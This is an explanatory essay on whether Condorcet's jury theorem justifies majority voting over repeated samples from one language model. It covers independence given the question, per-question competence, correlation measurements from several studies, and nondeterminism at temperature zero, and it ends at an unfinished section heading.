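# Jury theorems and majority votes over repeated samples from one language model

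## The jury theorem and the practice of voting over samples

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that decide by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them right. If each member is somewhat more likely to pick the right answer than the wrong one, and the members judge independently, the majority is right more often than any single member, and a very large group is almost never wrong. The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published the idea in 1785, in an essay on majority decisions. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) recount in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that it was then forgotten for over a century, until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. Since then, people have used it mostly to argue for democracy.

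More recently, people have also applied the theorem to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. A common remedy is to ask many times and keep the most common answer. People who explain why this works tend to cite Condorcet's theorem. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, calls such voting the standard approach in competition mathematics and writes that it "rests on the Condorcet Jury Theorem". Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe the practice in the same terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same argument without naming Condorcet: if the model is right with probability above 0.5, a majority over independent samples approaches 100% accuracy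 as their number grows.

Condorcet's jurors were different people, though, while these votes all come from one model. Whether the theorem still applies depends on its exact assumptions.

### What the theorem states

Let n voters, with n odd so that nobody has to break a tie, choose between two answers. Exactly one answer is correct, and it is correct however anyone votes. (Without a fact of this kind there is nothing for the theorem to be about, so it applies to sums and diagnoses and not to matters of taste.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out two premises:

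- Independence: whether one voter is right carries no information about whether the others are.
- Competence: every voter is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than 1/2.

Given both conditions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with n and converges to 1. The encyclopedia compares the voters to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, most of them become more likely to land on the favoured side.

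The binomial formula gives the exact probability. Write P(n) for the chance of a correct majority among n voters, and C(n, h) for the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. Then

P(n) = the sum of C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, for h from (n + 1)/2 up to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly h voters are right, and the sum runs over every h that makes a majority. If each voter is right with probability p = 0.7, a majority of three voters is right with probability 0.784, which is the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With eleven voters, the sum runs from h = 6 to h = 11 and is about 0.92.

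| Voters (n) | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.500 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.500 | 0.247 |
| 101 | above 0.9999 | 0.500 | about 0.02 |

In the last column, where each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and in the limit it is always wrong. Grofman and his co-authors include this case in their statement of the theorem. The majority's reliability falls towards 0 when each voter's is below one half, and stays at one half when each voter's is exactly one half. A voter who is right 40% of the time is wrong 60% of the time, so the majority becomes reliably wrong by the same arithmetic that makes a jury of better voters reliably right.

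Why should reliability grow with every addition, and not just eventually? Consider what two extra voters can change. They overturn the result only if the existing voters stood one vote apart and both newcomers side with the minority. Let m = (n + 1)/2, the smallest possible majority. The newcomers rescue a wrong majority with probability C(n, m) · pᵐ⁺¹ · (1 − p)ᵐ, and they spoil a right one with probability C(n, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁺¹. Subtracting gives the net gain:

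P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ · (2p − 1).

Every factor is positive except possibly the last, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 1/2. Going from one voter to three at p = 0.7 adds 1 × 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, the increase from 0.700 to 0.784 in the table.

The convergence to 1 has a different, easier proof. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p as n grows. If p is above one half, that share eventually stays above one half too, so the majority is right.

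In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish these two conclusions as the growing-reliability thesis and the infallibility thesis. They defend the first and think the second is false in almost all real applications. A group could improve with every added member and still level off at, say, 85% accuracy. For someone paying for answers from a language model, the first thesis bears on whether extra answers are worth buying, and the second on whether enough of them would bring near-certainty.

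How fast the majority improves as voters are added depends heavily on p. A majority of thirteen voters is correct more than 99% of the time when p = 0.8, but only about 53% of the time when p = 0.51. In both cases the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows, but with p = 0.51 the group would have to be enormous to get close.

### Why one model gives many answers

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token that might come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two runs from the same prompt can draw different tokens at any step, and may then follow different lines of reasoning to different answers.

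A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only other candidate 0.2, T = 1 leaves both unchanged, T = 0.5 raises the first probability to about 0.94, and T = 2 lowers it to about 0.67. As T approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time, a method called greedy decoding. Repeated runs then give essentially the same text, so a majority vote over them adds nothing.

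Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 7, 2026, a request that sets the temperature for Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Anyone who wants to vote over that model's answers has to accept the spread that the provider's setting produces.

A sample is one answer drawn in this way, with a fixed prompt and fixed settings. A vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning that led to them. Many different chains of text can end in "18", and the probability that a sample answers "18" is the sum of their probabilities. Each question x therefore has a probability distribution over final answers. The probability of the correct answer is the model's per-question accuracy, p(x), which takes the place of Condorcet's p.

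### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the method its usual name, self-consistency. They prompted a model with a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then drew many samples, took the final answer from each (for arithmetic, the first number after "The answer is"), and returned the most common answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines self-consistency in the same way.

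The rationale for voting over samples was that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Condorcet's theorem allows only one wrong answer, so it cannot describe how wrong answers are spread out.

Wang and colleagues call their rule a majority vote, and nearly everyone has followed them, but it is strictly a plurality vote, because the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half of the total. If 14 of 40 samples answer "18", 9 answer "26", and the other 17 are scattered over a dozen different numbers, "18" wins with 35% of the vote. When only two answers are possible and n is odd, majority and plurality voting always pick the same winner, so the classical theorem can ignore the difference, but most questions people ask language models allow more than two answers.

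The best-known result from 2022 is for PaLM-540B, then one of Google's largest models, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Greedy decoding got 56.5% of the questions right, and a vote over 40 samples at temperature 0.7 got 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to its text, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, which was no better than counting every sample equally.

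These figures are not two points on Condorcet's curve, at one voter and at forty, because the baseline was greedy decoding rather than a single random sample, and both percentages are averages over a whole benchmark. Such an average has little to do with the theorem's p. In the same results, voting raised the accuracy of UL2-20B, a much smaller model, from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. If every sample on every question had been right with probability 0.041, a majority of forty would almost never have been right. Voting could still help because the model did far better than 4.1% on some questions, and because the winning answer needed only a plurality.

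The procedure has hardly changed since it was used with PaLM. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, used it as the baseline in a study of 150 questions from recent mathematics contests. They drew 16 responses per question from each of three openly available reasoning models, ignored responses without a usable final answer, and kept the most frequent of the remaining answers. Across the three models, the vote was right 78.4% of the time. Nitarach's entry in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad contest modified the procedure. It ran eight attempts per problem with the same prompt at temperature 1.0, but it gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident and stopped early once four attempts agreed. It scored 39.3 out of 50 on average over 21 runs.

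### Where nobody holds the answers

We can measure how well voting does on GSM8K without a theorem, because the questions come with answers. When a person or a program can easily check any proposed answer, voting is a poor way to choose, since checking can find the right answer even if only one sample in forty is correct.

The theorem is useful when there is no answer key or checker, because agreement among the samples is then the only evidence available, and some argument has to connect agreement with truth. Sasahara and colleagues note that people increasingly turn to AI for exactly the questions they cannot assess on their own, and that someone in this position can see how the votes split but not which side is right. Such a person cannot look up whether p is 0.7 or 0.4, and the first and last columns of the table lead to opposite advice about adding voters.

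The same gap appears in training. In 2025 Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on questions without known answers. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes the steps: sample several responses to a question, group them by final answer, treat the majority's answer as correct, and reward each response that matches it. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a large family of successors has followed. A wrong majority in ordinary use produces one wrong answer, but in training the error is rewarded and becomes more likely next time. *DE-Venus* warns that samples from one model may share their mistakes and so reinforce them.

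*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a majority-vote label can be wrong. The model's modal answer, the one it is most likely to give, may be incorrect, or it may be correct but lose the vote in a particular batch of samples. Drawing more samples corrects only the second kind of error.

Much therefore depends on Condorcet's two premises, independence and competence. Samples from the same model are independent only for a fixed question. Competence has to hold on the question being asked, and a model's accuracy varies from one question to the next. Ma and Zhang's results give some reason to doubt that both premises hold for every question. In 12.3% of their cases, none of the 16 responses contained the correct answer. If the responses had been independent, each with a better than even chance of being right, that should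 have happened in fewer than one in 65,000 cases.

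## Whether samples from one model are independent voters

The cases in which all 16 of Ma and Zhang's responses were wrong can occur even if the samples are independent. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, 16 independent samples will all be wrong with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. They fail together because the question is hard for that model, without any sample influencing another.

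The correlation between repeated samples depends on what the observer already knows about the question. Fifteen wrong answers tell an observer a good deal about the sixteenth if all they know is that the question came from a mathematics contest, and they should expect another wrong answer. But if they already know that p(x), the model's probability of answering correctly, is 0.05, they learn nothing about the sixteenth response from the other fifteen. This is why researchers report correlations from almost 0 to 1 for what sounds like a single procedure.

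### Independent given what?

Two votes are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given some fact if this holds once that fact is known. Votes can have either property without the other.

Condorcet's premise is that votes are independent given the correct answer, although short statements of it often omit that condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) include it in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, where they compare voters to tosses of a "predictor coin" whose shape depends on which answer is correct. A few tosses reveal something about the shape, and so about later tosses, but a person who knows the correct answer already knows the shape and learns nothing more from the earlier tosses.

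They argue that even this premise usually fails, including for voters who never communicate. Their example is a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. If all the advisers rely on the same published figures, and those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of them will be wrong, even if they reason well. A shared theory can have the same effect, and so can weather that gives everyone a headache. Given that a recession is coming, one adviser's mistake is evidence that the figures are misleading, and therefore that other advisers are mistaken too. The judgements are independent only if every common cause is held fixed, as well as the correct answer.

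Nobody can list all the common causes behind a human jury's votes, but votes sampled from a single language model have only a few: the question, the prompt, the model and its settings. A user can hold all of these fixed.

### One question, many draws

Suppose a program sends the same prompt x to the same model n times. Every run starts from the same text, so the probabilities for the first token are the same. Each run then picks its tokens using fresh random numbers, and one run's output does not affect another's. The samples are therefore independent and identically distributed. Each is right with the same probability p(x), and any two are both right with probability p(x)².

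Sasahara and colleagues treat the binomial formula as an exact law for repeated samples from a fixed model, but only as a baseline to compare the real votes with for a panel of different AI advisers. The law holds even when the model is no better than chance. Samples on a question where p(x) is 0.3 are just as independent as samples on one where it is 0.9. Nowak (2025) also assumes independence in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, which analyses how often a model's answers to one prompt agree.

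Samples from one model share the misconceptions it learned from its training text. But p(x), the chance that a sample answers question x correctly, already accounts for any misconception present in every run. Such a misconception lowers the model's competence on that question and leaves no further link between samples once p(x) is fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann find the same trade-off for people. An independence premise that holds the common causes fixed needs a new competence premise to go with it, because a voter who is usually reliable may be unreliable under those particular causes.

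### Many questions and de Finetti's theorem

Now suppose someone picks a question at random from a benchmark and draws two samples for it. Half the questions are easy, with p(x) = 0.9, and half are hard, with p(x) = 0.3. The average accuracy, s, is 0.6.

Both samples are right with probability 0.81 on an easy question and 0.09 on a hard one, which averages to 0.45. Two unconditionally independent voters with accuracy 0.6 would both be right with probability only 0.36. If the first sample is right, the second is right with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If the first is wrong, the second is right with probability 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. These probabilities differ because checking the first sample against an answer key gives evidence about whether the question is easy or hard, not because the first sample affects the second.

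To derive the general formula, let Y₁ equal 1 if the first sample is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define Y₂ the same way for the second sample.

- Each has mean s and variance s(1 − s), as any yes-or-no variable with mean s does.
- For a fixed question, both are right with probability p(x)². Over randomly drawn questions, they are both right with probability E[p(x)²], where E stands for the average over questions.
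- Their covariance is therefore E[p(x)²] − s², which is the variance of p(x).

Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single vote gives the intraclass correlation:

rho = Var(p(x)) / [s(1 − s)].

In the example, p(x) is always 0.3 away from its mean, so its variance is 0.09 and rho is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. This equals the difference between 0.75 and 0.375 above because, for two samples on the same randomly drawn question, rho is always the second sample's chance of being right when the first is right minus its chance when the first is wrong.

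Rho is 0 only if every question is equally hard for the model, and 1 only if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong. Rho therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

Putting an average accuracy into Condorcet's formula ignores this correlation. For an average accuracy of 0.6, the formula gives a majority of three voters a 0.648 probability of being right. In the example, a majority of three is right with probability 0.972 on easy questions and 0.216 on hard ones, an average of 0.594, which is slightly worse than the 0.6 from a single sample.

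This picture rests on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti about exchangeable votes, for which order makes no difference, so "right, right, wrong" is as likely as "wrong, right, right". Samples on a randomly drawn question are exchangeable, since nothing distinguishes the third from the first. De Finetti proved that any exchangeable series of yes-or-no results that could go on forever behaves as if somebody had picked a coin at random from a collection of differently biased coins and then tossed it repeatedly. The results are dependent only because an observer does not know which coin was picked. The coin is just a mathematical device in most applications, but here it corresponds to the question, which determines the bias, p(x).

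Exchangeable votes of this kind are therefore never negatively correlated, since a variance cannot be negative. Without the condition that the sequence can go on forever, exchangeable votes can be negatively correlated. If a bag holds only two balls, one marked "right" and one marked "wrong", and someone draws both, the draws are exchangeable but always opposite, and no third draw is possible. Samples from a model meet the condition because one can always draw another. In *Condorcet's jury theorem in light of de Finetti's theorem*, Ladha (1993) used de Finetti's result to prove a jury theorem for interchangeable voters, which Dietrich and Spiekermann later generalised.

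### Measuring both correlations in one set of samples

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the correlation both ways on the same data. They used a public log of answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The log covers five sessions, each with 256 samples per problem at temperature 0.8. A single sample was right about 27% of the time.

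To estimate the correlation within a question, they compared each problem's success rate across the five sessions. The binomial formula gives the variation expected by chance if samples are independent, and any variation beyond that is evidence of dependence among samples in the same session. The estimated correlation was 0.0007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. At that level, one right answer raised the chance of another on the same question by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The interval excludes zero, so the logged samples may not all be independent draws. By the usual variance formula, a correlation of 0.0007 would make the variance of the number of right answers in a 256-sample session about 18% larger than under exact independence.

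When Bay and Yearick pooled the same samples over all 500 problems, the correlation was 0.401. Average accuracy was 27%, so a sample is right about 56% of the time when another sample on the same problem is right, and about 16% of the time when the other is wrong.

They connect the two figures with an identity from survey statistics. If rho_b is the correlation due to differences in difficulty between questions, and rho_w is the correlation that remains within a question, then

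rho = rho_b + (1 − rho_b) · rho_w.

For this log, the separate estimates of rho_b and rho_w give a pooled correlation of 0.402, compared with 0.401 measured directly. Nearly all of this correlation comes from differences between questions.

Bay and Yearick also analysed older logs with 10,000 samples per problem from two larger Llama models, on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes. The between-question correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. Although the 70-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time on GSM8K, it still had a correlation of 0.41 because its errors were concentrated on a small share of the problems.

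All of these models date from 2024, and current ones would produce different pooled figures on the same benchmarks. The near-zero figure within questions is more likely to hold for them too, because it depends on how the software draws tokens rather than on the model's knowledge. But it comes from one small model in one log, and other ways of running a model could produce less independent samples.

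### Why other studies find correlations near 1

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, seem to find the opposite. They had 28 models check 1,557 items: factual claims, worked solutions to arithmetic problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted "approve" or "reject" on every item four times, once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7, giving 174,384 votes. The correlation between resamples of the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three resamples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. The loss is the share of good items rejected plus a weighted share of bad items accepted, so rejecting everything has a loss of 1.

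These results are compatible with Bay and Yearick's because Li and Hai held the correct verdict fixed rather than the item. They computed correlations separately among the good items and among the bad items, which matches the classical form of Condorcet's premise. But some false claims are easy for the model to spot and it misses others every time, so two votes on the same claim still tend to be right or wrong together. The figure to compare with Li and Hai's correlations is therefore the pooled 0.40, not 0.0007.

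They also used a different measure. A latent correlation treats each vote as the visible result of a hidden score: the model approves if the score falls on one side of a cutoff and rejects if it falls on the other. The hidden scores follow a bell curve, and the latent correlation is how strongly two of them must be correlated to reproduce the observed agreement. It is usually larger than the ordinary correlation between the votes themselves. When votes go each way half the time, the conversion is

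ordinary correlation = (2/π) · arcsin(latent correlation).

A latent correlation of 0.84 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.63, and an ordinary correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a latent one of about 0.59. The choice of measure explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

Much of the rest probably comes from the task, since a one-word verdict leaves little room for variation. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, with "reject" as the only alternative, then at temperature 0.7 it approves with probability 0.96. When p(x) is close to 0 or 1 on almost every item, its variance is nearly as large as s(1 − s), and rho is nearly 1. The draws on each item can still be independent, but three draws give hardly more information than one because they nearly always agree.

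When Li and Hai let five of the models reason step by step before giving a verdict on 200 of the factual claims, the latent correlation on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (interval 0.60 to 0.98). Writing out the reasoning gives the samples more places to diverge. But the estimate is based on four models, because the fifth voted too uniformly to measure. The starting value of 1.00 was also the upper limit of the estimation method, so it is better read as too close to 1 to distinguish from 1.

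Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, avoid the latent-scale problem by using the ordinary correlation. Seven openly available models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether proposed answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model rated 250 items ten times with each of three prompt versions at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgements. On the 150 items from the benchmark's balanced half, the correlation among items with the same true label was between 0.50 and 0.93. For estimating a model's error rate, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation was not clearly related to a model's size or to whether it reasoned by default, so the drop that Li and Hai saw with reasoning may not be general.

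Zhang and Martinez's data show that ratings are not independent given only the true label. They present this as evidence against the assumption that repeated samples are independent draws around a stable propensity for each item, but their test cannot show that. It compares the spread of ratings among items with the same true label to the spread that a single shared probability would produce. The observed spread will be larger whenever items differ in difficulty, even if the draws are independent. Their remedy, a beta-binomial model, keeps the assumption. Each item has its own probability of approval, drawn from a flexible family of curves called beta distributions, and the ratings are independent given that probability. This matches de Finetti's picture, in which each item is like a coin drawn from a collection and flipped repeatedly.

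The weaker claim still has practical consequences. The standard way to estimate a model's error rates without an answer key assumes that its ratings are independent given the true label. Zhang and Martinez applied this method in 42 settings, and it underestimated the total error rate (the rate of wrong approvals plus the rate of wrong rejections) in all of them, typically by 0.31. When ratings are highly correlated, many items get either zero or ten approvals out of ten. If the ratings were independent, such unanimity would be likely only if the model rarely erred, so the method produces a low error estimate.

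The measurements line up once the table states what each study held fixed:

| Study | Held fixed, besides model and settings | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick, within a question | The question | Ordinary | 0.0007 |
| Bay and Yearick, pooled | Nothing further | Ordinary | 0.40 |
| Zhang and Martinez | The correct verdict | Ordinary | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| Li and Hai | The correct verdict | Latent | Median 1.00, mean 0.84 |

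Only the top row is about whether samples on one question depend on each other. The other rows mostly reflect how much p(x) varies across questions.

### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, all n runs should in theory produce the same text, so p(x) is either 0 or 1 on any question. The vote then consists of one voter counted n times, and rho across questions equals 1.

On actual servers, however, identical requests can produce different texts even at temperature zero. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 such requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts, which began to diverge around the 103rd token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the source of that experiment, traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example,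 (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is ranked first, and the text may diverge from there.

These accidental differences are a poor source of extra votes because they matter only at near-ties, and 80 different texts may contain far fewer different final answers. Requests that run under the same load also share the same arithmetic, so their votes can come in clusters. Software that fixes the order of addition made all 1,000 texts identical. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two common serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, now offer this, but that it is used mainly for debugging and verification because it slows the server.

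Rounding also has an effect at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it shifts token probabilities, noticeably for those between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligibly for those near 0 or 1. So p(x) can change slightly with the state of the server. Samples drawn under the same conditions share that change, which makes them correlated. The formula derived above describes this correlation, with serving conditions in place of questions. Bay and Yearick's 0.0007 suggests that any such effect was very small in their log.

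### What breaks exact independence

Sasahara and colleagues say that changes in the prompt, the model version or the serving conditions can stop the exact law from holding. How much harm a change does depends on whether the samples share it. Suppose a question has two possible wordings, and the model is right with probability 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the other. If each sample gets its own randomly chosen wording, the votes are still independent, with accuracy 0.6. If one wording is picked at random and used for every sample, the wording is a common cause, and the votes have a correlation of 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17, for anyone who does not know which wording was used.

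Serving conditions can change without the user's knowledge. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and provides a system fingerprint to help track the changes. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that identical requests can produce different outputs even when the server handles them one at a time, depending on whether it reuses stored calculations for the beginning of the prompt. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Samples collected from two providers may therefore come from two different voters, even if the model has the same name at both.

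Nowak's examples are shared randomness and caching. A generator produces the random numbers used to pick tokens, and a user can often set its starting value, called the seed. Reusing one seed for every sample tends to reproduce the same text at any temperature, so one vote is again counted many times. The text may still vary a little because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed controls the random picks but not the rounding. Caching has the same effect as reusing a seed, because the system stores its first reply to a prompt and returns it whenever that prompt comes in again.

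Finally, samples can share text. Bay and Yearick observe that attempts with a long common opening are more alike than attempts that branch early. Beam search, a method that extends several promising partial texts at once, often produces answers with common openings, so *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats it as going beyond independent sampling. Answers are even more closely linked when a model reads earlier ones before giving its own, because its prompt then contains any mistakes in those answers.

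## Whether the model is competent on the question being asked

Fixing the question makes samples from one model independent, but the theorem's accuracy condition then applies to p(x), the model's accuracy on that one question. People usually know only a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, which can be above one half while p(x) is below it. For example, a model can average 0.6 with accuracy just under one half on almost 80% of the questions, if it always gets the rest right.

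In the earlier example, p(x) was 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. With the average of 0.6, Condorcet's formula gives a majority of 101 samples about a 98% chance of being right. The actual figure is 50%, because the majority is nearly always right on the easy questions and nearly always wrong on the hard ones.

Sasahara and colleagues warn that a benchmark average is not the p of their model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires a probability above 0.5 but doesn't specify whether this is the probability for one question or an average over many. Readers could easily mistake the figure it cites just before this, PaLM-540B's 56.5% on GSM8K, for p.

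### Questions on which the model is usually wrong

The problem is clearest in yes-or-no judgements, where the threshold is exactly one half. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a piece of AI-written work met a stated requirement, and compared the verdicts with human labels. GPT-OSS-120B judged each requirement in a set of coding tasks nine times. On 80.2% of the requirements, most of its nine verdicts were right, and a majority of seven was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, and a majority of seven 2.4%.

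Peng and colleagues used the same nine verdicts to sort the requirements and to score the votes, which somewhat exaggerates the split. But a group on which the model is right only one time in ten cannot consist mainly of requirements where it is about as likely to be right as wrong.

An average can also hide what voting does to individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9%, yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. The average rose because a few questions gained a lot, as much as 66 percentage points. (With four options an answer can win with less than half of the votes, so the threshold here is not exactly one half.)

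### Dietrich's dilemma

Before anyone voted over samples from language models, Dietrich (2008) argued in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that the theorem's premises of competence and independence cannot both be justified at once. His example is a criminal court. Judges seem competent because cases with misleading evidence are rare, so each judge is right in more than half of all cases. They also seem independent within any one case, because they cannot see each other's ballots and the evidence and everything else they share is fixed. A large enough court therefore seems nearly infallible, but this conclusion combines competence across all cases with independence within a single case.

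The argument assumes competence on a case picked at random but independence on one particular case, so the meaning of "probability" changes halfway through. Dietrich objects that the same argument can't use both meanings.

To make this precise, Dietrich defines a decision problem as a correct answer together with the circumstances the voters face. The circumstances are all the common causes of the votes, from the evidence to the temperature of the room. Only private causes remain free to vary, such as how well each judge slept. The argument then goes premise by premise:

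- Independence holds given the problem, because all the common causes are fixed.
- Given the problem, competence may be above or below one half. If an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer, most judges will get that case wrong, however good they are in general.
- The evidence for competence is a record over many problems. It supports a claim about a randomly drawn problem, but for a randomly drawn problem the votes are not independent, for the same reason as with the economic advisers.

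| | One fixed problem | A problem drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Holds | Fails |
| Competence | Unknown | Usually holds, as an average |

We know that a premise of the jury theorem is false when the problem is random, but when the problem is fixed, we just don't know whether the voters are competent on it. Finding out is hard because the evidence may be misleading, meaning that it points away from the truth, and an observer generally has to know the truth already to recognise this. Dietrich suggests that finding out whether the voters are competent on a problem could be even harder than solving it.

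All of this also applies to samples from one model, with less idealisation than for judges. Samples for the same question differ only because of the random numbers that pick the tokens, so independence given the question holds almost exactly. The model's competence is as uncertain as the judges' was. Suppose 95 out of 100 samples answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Then p(x) is about 0.95 if "yes" is correct and about 0.05 if it is not. More samples make both estimates more precise but don't show which one is right.

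A user could instead read p as personal confidence, and be 80% sure that any given sample is right after seeing the model do well before. Dietrich calls this a condition of trust rather than competence. Independence fails again under this reading, because each wrong sample should lower the user's confidence in the next.

### Arguing from other questions to this one

The dilemma would disappear for a class of questions if p(x) were the same for every question in it. Average and per-question accuracy would then be equal, rho would be zero, and a good record on the class would establish that the model is competent on every member. Choosing a narrow class may come close to achieving this for routine tasks, such as adding two three-digit numbers.

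However, a model can be competent on one question and not on another even when both share a subject and a level of difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that 38 models averaged 0.587 accuracy on problems from a graduate economics exam, with accuracy on individual problems ranging from 0.003 to 0.987. These figures pool all the models, so they are not values of p(x) for any one of them. Still, if each model contributed equally, none can have been right on the hardest problem more than about 12% of the time, and none can have fallen much below one half on the easiest. Practically every model was therefore competent on the easiest problem but far from competent on the hardest.

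Dividing the class further helps only if one knows where to divide it. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer filmed by a security camera. In a class made up of such cases, the cases are all alike and jurors are incompetent on every one. If one keeps narrowing the class, it eventually contains only the question being asked, and nobody has a record of the model's accuracy on that question.

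A better argument uses labelled questions of the same kind. The tester has to sample each question repeatedly, because one answer per question gives only the average accuracy. That average can hide large differences between models, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* by asking each question in several equivalent wordings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, two Llama models had average accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. Yet one had a 10-point higher chance of answering a question correctly in all of five wordings, and a 9.3-point lower chance of answering it correctly in at least one.

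Suppose the tester finds that p(x) exceeds one half on 90% of the labelled yes-or-no questions. If the new question is a random draw from the same source, the model is competent on it with probability 0.9, and a majority vote over very many samples will be right with about that probability. This figure is an estimate from the labelled questions, and drawing more samples on the new question will not bring it closer to 1.

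The estimate also depends on how well the labelled questions represent the new one. People probably take votes more often on questions they find difficult, which may be the ones that mislead the model. Even rewording a question can change the result. Faghih and colleagues found that, for a typical model, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result from most equivalent wordings on 11.3% of MMLU questions. The figure was 15.3% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

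The labels can also be wrong. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 medical questions. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of those 107. A model may therefore seem incompetent on such a question only because the key is faulty, and a faulty key can also give a model credit for a mistake.

One could presume that a good model is competent unless there is some sign otherwise. Dietrich accepts a presumption of this kind for natural classes of problems, because a voter who was wrong more often than right could notice this and start reversing every judgement, so incompetence across a whole class should not last. But reversal needs feedback, and it applies to the class as a whole. Reversing only the wrong judgements would require knowing which they are. If GPT-OSS-120B had reversed all its verdicts in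 Peng and colleagues' test, it would have corrected those on the fifth of requirements where it was usually wrong and spoiled those on the other four fifths.

The presumption of competence is stronger for better models. Althoubi (2026), *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight samples per problem. Fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 36.9% of problems without reasoning and 13.6% with it. Users therefore have better grounds for presuming competence on similar problems when reasoning is on. But the presumption is still a probability taken over many problems, and that probability limits how much confidence even a large majority can justify.

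### Jurors who share the same evidence

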